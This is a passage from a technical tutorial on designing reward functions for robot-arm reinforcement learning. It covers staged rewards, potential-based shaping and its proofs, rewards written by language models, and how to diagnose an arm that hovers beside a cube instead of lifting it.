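An agent that is still learning seldom gets past the temporary drop in reward to stack the brick. If it lowers the brick for five steps and raises it again, it loses 1.25 in reward. Small random variations in its movements mostly produce such incomplete attempts, and training makes them less likely. If a failed attempt loses the brick for the rest of the episode, trying to stack earns more on average than holding the brick only when the agent succeeds more than 28% of the time (25 ÷ 90). The smooth term guides the agent to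 the stacking position, but it also rewards holding the brick nearby with up to 0.5 per step, which raises this threshold to 56%.

The best repair is to keep the holding reward going until the next reward starts, for example by checking whether the fingers are gripping the brick rather than how high it is. To find such gaps before training, a designer can run a successful scripted or human-controlled attempt through the reward code, plot the reward at each step, and look for long dips, where an agent could stop. Lee and colleagues publish such a plot, covering 300 steps of an episode from approach to release.

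The conditions that switch stages on also need checking. Lee and colleagues have a stage for holding the upper block over the lower one, but their formula, as printed, switches it on whenever the upper block is within about 17 centimetres of its target point, even if the block is lying untouched in the basket. The agent would then earn nothing extra for reaching and grasping, and could increase its reward by pushing the block closer. Their agents learned to stack anyway. Requiring a grasp for this stage, as ManiSkill does, would prevent the problem.

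### How much each stage should be worth

A common rule is to give more reward per step in each stage than the agent can get in any earlier stage. The table shows how several designs apply this rule.

| Reward per step | Beside the object, fingers open | Object lifted, far from its goal | Last stage before success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues, with smooth terms | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
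| robosuite, stacking | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| robosuite, pick and place | 0.1 | up to 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| ManiSkill, stacking | 2 | 4 | 6.75 | 8 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The ratios between the rewards for successive stages matter more than their absolute values. As in the earlier calculation for robosuite's lifting task, the current reward divided by the next one gives the success rate above which an attempt is worthwhile, even if a failure forfeits all reward. In the stacking task, hovering beside the cube earns 0.25 and lifting it earns 1, so trying to lift it is worthwhile above a success rate of 25%. At the last stage before success, the threshold is 75%.

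A high ratio near the end is less of a problem when the last action is easy. In ManiSkill's stacking task, the 6.75 is for a cube that already sits on the other one with the gripper still around it, and opening the fingers there seldom fails. Releasing an object above a bin is riskier, and in robosuite's pick-and-place task the robot also loses reward while the object falls. If the fall takes four steps, the robot loses at least 0.6 per step, or about 2.4 in total. It then gains 0.3 per step for having succeeded, so it breaks even after about eight more steps.

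One simple approach is to make success worth far more than anything else. *Meta-World*'s first pick-and-place reward came close to this, with a maximum of around 1,200 per step, according to *Meta-World+* (2025), a later revision of the benchmark. Its designers wrote that reward first, then cut or modified it for the other tasks. A later version keeps the reward between 0 and 10 per step in every task, so that returns from different tasks are closer in size. When a single agent learns many tasks, errors in a task with very large rewards can dominate its training. Shrinking every term by the same factor reduces the whole reward without changing which behaviour earns the most.

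### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write staged rewards. In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a plain English description of the task and a Python summary of the simulator's objects and functions. In some experiments they added an example of a working reward for a similar task. GPT-4 wrote the reward function, then a program ran the code and returned any error messages for the model to correct. This step reduced the share of code with errors from 10% to nearly zero, but it could not detect a reward function that ran without errors and rewarded the robot for hovering.

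The researchers tested the method on 17 manipulation tasks from Meta-World and an earlier version of ManiSkill. On 13 of them, agents trained with the generated rewards did about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the language model, because the researchers had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and then used the same settings for the generated ones.

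Stacking a cube was one of the harder tasks because the robot had to reach, grasp, place and release. Rewards that GPT-4 wrote in a single round did not solve it reliably. Xie and colleagues then watched videos of the trained robot and described in ordinary language what was going wrong, and GPT-4 revised its code. Two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had been given an example for its first version. Feedback helped less when it had not. These results come from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models write much better code, so the results are a poor guide to how often generated rewards fail today.

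Eureka, another system from 2023, replaces the human viewer with statistics from training. The language model proposes several reward functions, the system trains an agent with each, and the model uses the resulting statistics to write the next versions. The search keeps whichever reward produces the best result on a separate success test. This test matters even more than it does with a hand-written reward, because the search will favour any reward that exploits a flaw in it. If the language model also writes the test, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the reward and the test, so a person should check the test against videos.

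Comparing each episode's return with its outcome can help show why a generated reward failed, which the success rate alone doesn't. If failed episodes have returns as high as successful ones, the reward probably favours the wrong behaviour. If the few successes have much higher returns than the failures, the reward ranks the outcomes correctly and the agent may not be learning from it. The comparison needs some successful episodes, which a scripted policy can supply if the trained agent has none.

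## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The calculations so far were meant to find a bonus large enough to outweigh hovering. A designer can instead write the shaping so that hovering adds nothing to the return, whatever the size of the bonus. Researchers developed this method in response to two failures in the 1990s that closely resembled hovering.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

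*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes the other case, which came from David Andre and Astro Teller. Their soccer-playing agent earned a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. According to Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the agent "vibrates" beside the ball to keep touching it and never tries to score.

### Charging for the way back

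In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle example to a few positions in a row. Reaching the goal at the end gives a reward of 100, and each step that doesn't reach it gives −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each trip forward and back gains 1. Without discounting or a time limit, going back and forth can yield more reward than finishing.

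The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each step back. A step back then gives a reward of −4, and the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything. The added rewards and penalties cancel over any route that returns to its starting point.

Rewarding progress without penalizing retreat still fails in recent experiments. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grid worlds and gave some of them this kind of bonus. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with the bonus, no agent learned the task.

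A designer can also stop the loop by rewarding each gain only once, as in the reward for new progress described earlier. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can still change which route an agent prefers. The penalty for going back avoids both the loop and this change in preference.

### The theorem and two proofs

Ng and colleagues turned the charge into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, that gives each state a number, usually a higher one for states closer to success. At every step the agent receives, on top of the task's own reward,

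F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and successive positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. By the theorem, adding the shaping term F leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

The shortest proof adds up the shaping over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_N:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Every potential except the first and the last cancels in this way, which mathematicians call telescoping, and the sum shrinks to

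γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts at s₀. The other term is zero if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In an episode that never ends, the term goes to zero as γᴺ shrinks, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same and a nearly best policy remains nearly best.

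Klassen gives another proof, which works with single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

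Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The reward on the right is now the shaped reward, r + F, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task and gives the value of each action in that task. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it cannot change which action is best.

Ng and colleagues assumed an agent that sees the full state, but a robot with a camera sees only part of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the sum of the shaping rewards telescopes along every path, whatever the agent sees, so the guarantee also covers agents with a limited view. A designer can therefore calculate Φ from the cube's exact position in the simulator while the policy receives only images.

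### What the theorem says about other rewards

The theorem also has a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if no potential produces a given shaping reward, then for some transition rules and some task reward, no policy that is best with the shaping is best without it. Such a shaping reward therefore fails in at least one possible task, but it may still work well in the task at hand.

Robosuite's staged reward for lifting, for example, is not potential-based, but a reliable lift still earns far more than hovering. A designer who uses such a reward has no guarantee that the best policy is unchanged and has to compare the returns case by case.

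Ng and colleagues state the converse with the proviso "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that knowing which states can follow which is often not enough to make other kinds of added reward safe. If the agent can reach different next states by choosing different actions, only added reward derived from a bounded potential is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every task that fits that description. Designers usually know much more than this, including the task reward, and the earlier break-even calculations rely on that knowledge.

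### The gripper under potential-based shaping

In the cube task, the curve 1 − tanh(10d) can serve as the potential Φ instead of as a reward per step. As the gripper moves from 30 centimetres to 2 centimetres away, Φ rises from almost zero to 0.80, and the arm earns a little less than 0.80. Each step of hovering there gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.80 = −0.008. At the end of the episode, the potential drops to zero and the arm loses 0.80, about what it gained on the approach.

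Discounted to the start of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to −0.005, the negative of the starting potential, whatever the arm does. Any positive success reward therefore makes lifting promptly the best policy, whereas under the ordinary proximity reward the success bonus had to exceed 88.

The risk of failure also no longer deters the arm from trying. An arm that knocks the cube off the table loses up to 0.80, but one that hovers loses the same 0.80 later. Discounted to the moment of the attempt, both losses are 0.80. Trying is therefore better than hovering at any success rate above zero, if only success earns task reward.

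A potential based on distance alone guides the gripper only as far as the cube. To guide the arm through the rest of the task, Φ must also rise when the arm grasps and lifts the cube. An existing staged reward can serve as Φ. ManiSkill's stacking reward, divided by 8, gives a potential of up to 0.25 when the gripper is beside the cube, at least 0.5 once the gripper holds it, and up to 0.84 when the cube is in place but not yet released. The arm then gains about 0.25 once for grasping the cube and loses about as much if it drops the cube.

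Ng and colleagues suggest choosing a potential close to the highest return available from each state. If Φ equalled that return exactly, the best action would always have an expected shaped reward of zero and any worse action a negative one, so the agent could judge an action after a single step. For a grid world in which an agent had to visit four numbered flags and then a goal, they estimated this value as

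Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t an estimate of the steps needed. Reaching, grasping, lifting and placing could fill the same role for a robot arm.

Some tasks need a different measure of progress. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) trains a policy to move an object into a position where a gripper can pick it up. Its potential depends on how far the object is from the nearest graspable configuration, not directly on the gripper's distance from the object.

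### Small steps with the wrong sign

The guarantee applies to the discounted total, but individual steps can still give misleading rewards. Suppose Φ = −d, with d in metres. A gripper standing still 10 centimetres from the cube receives 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.1 = +0.001 per step, and one standing still 30 centimetres away receives more, +0.003.

This doesn't make waiting the best policy. Standing still forever at 10 centimetres earns a total shaping reward of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, the same as moving straight to the cube, so the success reward makes going to the cube the better choice. But a learning algorithm receives individual rewards long before it can estimate the totals well, and here it receives a small reward for doing nothing.

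*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that some errors of this kind are unavoidable with a smooth potential. Negative potentials reward small retreats, and positive ones penalise small advances. With Φ = −d, a gripper 10 centimetres from the cube can back away by up to 1 millimetre in a step and still receive a positive shaping reward. With Φ = 1 − tanh(10d), a gripper 2 centimetres away loses reward unless it advances by more than about 0.8 millimetres in a step. The arm can move much faster than that, up to 2 centimetres per step, but a grasp may need the slow, careful movements that this potential penalises.

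Adding a constant to Φ in every state except the final ones changes the sign of the reward for standing still. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, Φ ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Adding 1 made the reward for standing still slightly negative, but it also reduced the reward for the last step into the goal by almost 1.

These small rewards can badly distort a training plot. Under the paper's formula, an agent that stands at the start for all 324 steps of an episode collects 3.24 in undiscounted shaping reward. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 in shaping reward and 0.94 for the goal. The idle agent would therefore rank first in a plot of undiscounted return, although the agent that reaches the goal has the higher discounted return. If training maximises the undiscounted sum, the designer should also set γ to 1 in the shaping formula, so that standing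 still earns no shaping reward.

### The end of the episode

The proof requires the final potential to be zero, which is easy to leave out of the code. If a 150-step episode ends with the arm hovering at a potential of 0.9, and the program calculates the last shaping reward as usual, the leftover term is 0.99¹⁵⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.2.

If the program does set the potential to zero after a successful lift, hovering has an advantage of 0.2. For a competent arm, a success reward of 1 at step 40 easily outweighs this, since it is worth about 0.67 from the start. For an arm that succeeds one time in twenty and loses the cube otherwise, the success reward would have to be about 6 to outweigh hovering. Shorter episodes make the error larger, because the potential left over after 50 steps, once discounted, is 0.54. Without discounting, the hovering arm keeps the full 0.9.

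Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the leftover term changes which ending is best. An agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of zero, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but this moves the problem to the states just before the end. Setting the final potential to zero removes the problem, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

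Grześ, and Müller and Kudenko, also set the potential to zero when an episode reaches its time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate it as usual, because their program, like some described earlier, adds the agent's estimate of later rewards when time runs out. In the shaped task, that estimate already includes −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term if the estimate is accurate. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract Φ(s_N) twice. The potential should therefore be zero when nothing follows the final step, and calculated as usual when the program adds an estimate of later rewards.

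When the potential is negative, setting its final value to zero gives the agent an immediate reward for any ending, including a crash. Under Φ = −d, an arm that hits the table 30 centimetres from the cube and ends the episode receives 0.3 on that step, while a 2-centimetre move towards the cube gives 0.023. Over a complete episode, shaping adds the same amount whether or not the arm crashes, so crashing is never best, but an inexperienced agent may try it often. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw this in a grid world with lava, where a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

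Müller and Kudenko found a failure that looks much like hovering. Their agent had to cross a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and they shifted the potential far below zero to offset that penalty. The agent then received a large reward whenever an episode ran out of time. In some runs, it got stuck moving back and forth into a square where an earlier episode had run out of time, and it did not reach the goal within the training budget.

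A positive potential has the opposite effect, because the shaping term subtracts it when the agent succeeds. If the arm completes the task from Φ = 0.9 and the success reward is 1, the last step gives only 0.1. With ManiSkill's stacking values unscaled, releasing the cube from a potential of 6.75 for a success reward of 1 would give −5.75. The best policy would still release the cube, but the agent's first success would look like a serious mistake. A success reward larger than the highest potential avoids this.

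### What the agent learns first

The theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't establish whether training finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping affects learning by comparing two agents that each keep a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. One agent receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but each of its estimates starts higher by Φ(s).

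After the same experience, both agents make the same correction to their tables. For the shaped agent, the correction depends on

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other agent's estimates already contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so its correction is the same. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the agents choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all such algorithms do, they behave identically.

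Shaping of this kind therefore works as a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess saves much exploration, and experience gradually corrects a bad one, but this can take longer than the training run. Shaping is exactly equivalent to setting the agent's starting estimates when the agent stores them in a table and the potential is fixed. A robot arm usually needs a neural network. The network's starting estimates are hard to set directly, which is one reason to use the shaping reward instead.

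A potential based on distance is a guess that being near the cube is good, and it contains no information about the fingers. Once the gripper reaches the cube, the agent is like one that starts each episode there with a sparse reward, and it still has to discover the grasp by chance. If the gripper first has to back away and turn, the shaping penalizes it for backing away. Potential-based shaping never makes hovering the best policy, but the arm can still hover because it is stuck in a local optimum.

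Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the agent's initial value estimates are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid a potential equal to the exact best return from each state. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but when they were −1 or 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Estimates that start too high make the agent try every action, and estimates that start too low make it repeat whichever action it happened to try first.

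The choice of distance measure also matters when an obstacle is in the way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal and on the length of the shortest open path, with ten training runs per condition. On the lava task, agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than without shaping, while the straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. A straight line from the gripper to a cube in a bin can likewise pass through the side of the bin.

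On another task with a narrower view, some runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected that the small rewards for standing still were the cause, but shifting the potential to remove them did not fix the problem. Their program also rescaled rewards during training, so the theory applies only approximately.

*Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that a robot arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never grasps it, because both end in a state of low potential. To fix this, the paper adds a second potential that records the milestones the arm has passed and does not fall when the arm drops the object. If this potential returns to zero at the end, it cannot change the total either, because the sum telescopes. It can change only the timing of the rewards, so that a late slip doesn't immediately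 cancel the reward for an earlier success.

Designers can also improve the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. The sum still telescopes as long as the agent loses the same value on leaving a state that it received on entering it.

### The "semantic trap"

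Many programs leave out γ and reward only the change in potential, Φ(next state) − Φ(state). The agent then gets exactly zero reward for standing still and loses by retreating what it gained by advancing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robo-Dopamine* that this reward, though it looks safe, teaches robots to stop short of finishing, which they call a semantic trap. In their system, Φ is a network's estimate of progress from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

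Their proof adds up the discounted rewards over T steps and collects the terms for each state:

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_T₋₁)) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

Tan and colleagues then let T grow without limit, so the last term disappears. The remaining sum increases with the time the robot spends at high progress. They conclude that the robot does best to reach a state of high progress quickly and stay there.

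The algebra is correct, but the conclusion fails in the simplest case. Suppose the robot is at 0.9 and can finish in one step. Finishing gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and hovering gives none. When success ends the episode, T is small and the last term, which the proof drops, contains the reward for finishing. If the episode continues after success, a robot that has finished stays at 1, and its sum is again larger than that of a robot waiting at 0.9.

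Rewriting the reward shows how large the bias is:

Φ(next) − Φ(now) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is an ordinary proximity reward, reduced to 1% of its strength at γ = 0.99. Hovering forever at 0.9 earns the robot 0.009 per step from this part, which adds up to 0.9 after discounting. Finishing at once is worth 1, because the robot keeps the final potential, so finishing is ahead by the same 0.1.

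The argument does hold when the robot has to give up progress before it can finish. Suppose a poor grip at 0.9 forces it to put the object down, spend 20 steps at 0.4 while regripping, and then complete the task. It loses 0.5 immediately and gains 0.6 twenty steps later, which discounting reduces to 0.49. The total is about −0.01, so without a separate success reward the robot does better by hovering. A success reward of more than about 0.011 makes finishing the better choice. The reward of 1 that Tan and colleagues use is discounted to 0.82 after the delay, far larger than the loss of about 0.01.

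The argument for including γ is stronger when a regrasp can fail. If a failed regrasp leaves the robot at 0.4 for good, then even with a success reward of 1, trying is better than hovering only if the robot succeeds more than 38% of the time. If γ multiplies the next state's potential and the final potential is zero, trying is better at any success rate. Including γ therefore helps most when the robot often fails, as robots do early in training.

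Tan and colleagues use the full potential-based formula, plus a reward of 1 when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. On three real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with this reward and 41.3% without the policy-invariant shaping. Without it, they report, the robot reached "good-enough" states and stagnated. If the robot still received the success reward of 1, discounting alone can hardly explain such a large drop, because finishing would still have been the best policy for a competent robot. Frequent failed attempts or errors in the estimated progress are more likely causes.

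## Finding out why an agent hovers, and what to change

Changing a hovering arm's reward means retraining it, which won't fix the hovering if the fault lies in the simulator or the learning process. A few short tests beforehand can narrow down the cause. Their order matters, because comparing the reward for grasping with the reward for hovering makes sense only if the arm can grasp.

### Can the arm grasp at all?

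The quickest test is to send the arm random commands and watch it. Every joint should move visibly, and the fingers should open and close. When Frizza first ran a new lifting task, the arm did not visibly move. Random commands made no difference, so the policy was not the cause. The program was scaling every command down to a movement too small to see.

Next, someone should try to lift the cube, either by remote control or with a short script that lowers the open gripper around the cube, closes the gripper and raises it. The script must use the same commands and speed limits as the policy. The user who posted *RL Lift env can't train successfully* had checked that the gripper could clamp in the simulator, which shows that the fingers work, but not that the policy has a command for closing them or that they can hold the object's weight. The success test should also register the lift.

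A successful lift shows that the task is possible, at least from that starting position. If the lift fails, the designer should look closely at the contact, since the fingers may be slipping, sinking into the cube or closing in the wrong place.

A task can be possible even if a script fails at it. Classmethod's *Isaac Lab and PPO-Based Reinforcement Learning Project for Bottle Grasping and Lifting* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that had to lift a bottle. A script could lift a bottle weighing 0.08 kg, but it raised a 0.62 kg bottle by only about 3 millimetres, and doubling the stiffness of the hand made no difference. A policy that made small corrections to the script's finger movements eventually lifted the heavy bottle in 766 of 768 trials. It had trained on bottles of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.62 kg in turn, each time starting from the network trained on the previous weight.

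The test should cover several starting positions. In an earlier attempt in the same project, the bottle's position varied by up to 1.5 centimetres in each direction, while the arm followed a fixed path and the policy controlled only the fingers. The hand often met the bottle in the wrong place and pushed it or knocked it over. The average reward reached about 0.91, but the success rate was zero. Changing the reward could not have helped, because the policy could not move the arm. Classmethod then trained a separate policy to control the shoulder and elbow, which brought the hand safely to a point beside the bottle in all 768 trials.

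### Does the grasp score higher than the hover?

Once a scripted grasp works, the designer can compare the training reward for a recording of it with the reward for a recording of a hover from the same starting position. The trained agent's own episodes are a good source of hovers because training has already optimized them for reward. The comparison should use the same discount factor and the same rules for ending an episode as training.

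In the earlier cube example, with a success bonus of 10, the scripted lift scores 34 and hovering scores 112. The reward is misspecified, and more training will only make the hover steadier. With a bonus of 200, the lift scores 224 and hovering still scores 112, so an arm that keeps hovering has failed to learn the behavior that scores higher.

If hovering scores higher than grasping, the remedy is to change the reward until grasping scores higher. *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) does this by setting the reward for moving on to the grasping stage above the maximum reward available in the approach stage. By the break-even rule, that maximum has to be the total over all the remaining steps, not the highest reward for a single step.

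If a successful grasp scores higher than hovering, it is worth scoring some failed attempts too, because at the agent's current success rate the average attempt may still score lower than hovering.

The same comparison works with more than two recordings. One of the eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is that when people agree one attempt is better than another, its reward should be higher. For the cube task, most people would rank a completed lift above a lift that ends in a drop, and both above a hover.

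*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a number that measures how closely a person's ranking matches the reward's. The number can be computed without knowing the correct reward, and potential-based shaping does not change it. In a user study, people given this number were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that produced good policies than people given only the reward functions.

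### What the training record shows

Besides the success rate, the designer should plot each reward term separately. Certain patterns point to particular faults.

| Pattern during training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The proximity reward is high and the fingers never close | The policy has no command for closing them, or closing them has cost it reward |
| The fingers close beside the cube but the cube never rises | The contact physics is poor, or the reward pays for closing on empty air |
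| The arm attempts grasps early on, then stops | Failed attempts cost more than the agent gains from the few successes |
| The arm succeeds now and then, but no more often over time | The algorithm is not learning from its successes |
| The lifting reward is high and the success rate is zero | The arm is holding the cube just below the required height, or the success test is faulty |

Hovering can come from a problem with exploration, where the agent never succeeds, or with optimisation, where it succeeds but doesn't improve. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a way to estimate which problem is limiting an agent. A simpler check is to search the training record for successful episodes. If there are none, the agent needs help reaching its first success, which changing the learning rate is unlikely to provide.

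Success rates during training can also be misleading, because training adds deliberate randomness to the policy's actions. Classmethod's arm policy succeeded in roughly 55–63% of episodes near the end of training, but in every trial once the randomness was turned off. The finger policy for the heaviest bottle performed best fairly early in training and then got worse. Testing several saved versions without randomness is therefore safer than judging the last one by its training record.

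The designer can also test whether the reward is at fault by temporarily making closing the fingers near the cube the agent's most rewarding action. If the fingers still don't close, the fault probably lies outside the reward.

### An arm that hovered for other reasons

Frizza's account from March 2026 shows how long someone can spend working on the reward when the fault is elsewhere. Frizza adapted a lifting task that already worked for one robot arm to another, the XArm Lite6, with the language model Claude doing most of the routine coding. To keep the problem simple, Frizza gave the policy the cube's position relative to the gripper instead of camera images. After Frizza corrected the scaling of the commands, the arm moved jerkily towards the cube and came close but never lifted it.

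Some of the faults were simple. The cube was too large for the gripper, and the policy's actions did not include moving the gripper. The reward also included a penalty for joints near the ends of their range, which discouraged the policy from opening or closing the gripper fully. Frizza fixed all three and cut the arm's movements to an eighth of their size to reduce the jerking, but the agent still did not learn the task.

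Some training runs were also crashing because the simulator produced impossible numbers. MuJoCo, the physics engine, can save the last 100 time steps before a crash. These recordings showed the arm passing through itself, so Frizza set the episode to end when that happened. Later recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed. Frizza had earlier made the contacts very stiff to stop the fingers sinking into objects, and this stiffness was producing enormous forces.

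Frizza operated the arm by hand and could not pick up the cube either, which showed that the simulated gripper was at fault. Replacing the gripper's detailed shape with a plain box greatly improved the contacts. Frizza also switched to a more accurate friction model and increased its resistance to slipping. The contacts could then go back to their normal stiffness, and crashes became rare. The task was now physically possible, but the agent still failed.

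The remaining problem was the jerking, which made it hard to hold the cube by friction. Frizza first changed the reward, extending an existing penalty on fast joint movements to all movements. But the penalty grew with the square of the speed, so a tremor at 0.1 radians per second was penalised only a hundredth as much as a movement at 1 radian per second. The jerking decreased but did not stop. Frizza then reduced the motors' gains, which set how hard they correct the difference between the commanded and the actual position. With lower gains, the agent finally learned to lift the cube.

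Throughout this work, Frizza also adjusted the reward to stop the hovering, adding a reward for closing the gripper near the cube and trying different weights and different curves for the distance and lifting terms. Frizza later called these changes "red herrings", because the agent learned best with the original reward once the other faults were gone. The reward for closing the gripper still helped to reveal the deeper problems.

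Frizza made the repairs one after another and kept each one, so the account does not show how much each contributed. It does show why adjusting the reward could seem promising, since a new reward could change where the arm hovered. But while the arm could not grasp, hovering was close to the best it could do under almost any reward, so it could hover somewhere new without getting closer to lifting the object.

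Knox and colleagues warn against adjusting a reward by trial and error until the agent performs better, because this can have unexamined consequences. They recommend using the agent's behaviour only to improve how the reward measures the outcome, or to adjust a separate shaping reward. In Frizza's case, trial and error could have produced a reward fitted to a broken gripper.

Frizza says the working example for the other arm limited the time spent on the reward. Such an example is a useful comparison only if little else has changed. The forum user's standard arm had also learned the lifting task, but the user had since changed the cube's starting positions and removed a reward term. Training the standard arm on the modified task would show whether the new robot or the other changes caused the failure.

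### How agents learn to leave the object alone

If the arm can grasp and the grasp scores higher, the agent is probably stuck in a local optimum. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, for example, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. They tried several rewards based on the distance between the object and its target, but the agent learned none of the tasks with any of them. Adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object did not help.

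In some of these experiments, the agent learned "not to touch the box at all". The researchers attributed this to the reward penalising moves in the wrong direction, so an agent that cannot yet control the box does better by leaving it alone. They also pointed out that the reward depended on distance at every step, while success meant being close enough at the end.

Their most successful distance reward, minus the squared distance to the target, discourages clumsy contact even when good and bad pushes are equally likely. Suppose the box is 20 centimetres from its target and a random push moves it 5 centimetres closer or further away. The penalty per step becomes 0.0225 or 0.0625, which averages 0.0425. If the agent doesn't touch the box, the penalty stays at 0.04.

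*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports the same thing in tasks without a robot arm. In one, the agent moved around a grid and switched squares on or off to copy a pattern. Early on, it mostly switched on the wrong squares, which increased its distance from the pattern, and it soon stopped switching squares at all. In another, an agent that had to build a structure in Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

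Obstacles can create local optima too. *Into My Arms* (2026) reports that when a humanoid robot's reward depends only on where an object ends up, the robot often pushes the object straight into an obstacle. The paper suggests that a local optimum causes this, and its method instead rewards the robot for moving the object along a path that the designer supplies. For a cube in a deep bin, such a path would go up and over the side.

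### Ways out of a local optimum

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers tried several ways to help agents get past such points. The methods differ mainly in whether they change the reward, what the agent learns from, or how training combines several rewards.

**Learning from missed targets.** Andrychowicz and colleagues went back to a sparse reward, which was −1 per step until the object reached its target and 0 once it was there. The policy received the target as an input. After each episode, hindsight experience replay stored the experience twice, once with the original target and once as if the target had been wherever the object ended up. A push that missed by 10 centimetres became a successful example of pushing the box to where it stopped. With this method, the agent solved all three tasks almost perfectly, while the same algorithm without it solved none.

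The method helps less before the first grasp. If the arm never touches the box, the substitute target is the box's own starting position, and the replay teaches nothing about moving it. To train the arm to pick up the box, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out the starts with the box in the gripper, and hindsight replay alone always failed at this task. The paper's own method, which added demonstrations, did much better.

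**Comparing two attempts.** Trott and colleagues kept the distance reward and added a second distance. The agent makes two attempts from the same start with the same target. If an attempt succeeds, it receives a reward of 1. Otherwise its reward is

min(0, −distance to the target + distance to where the other attempt ended)

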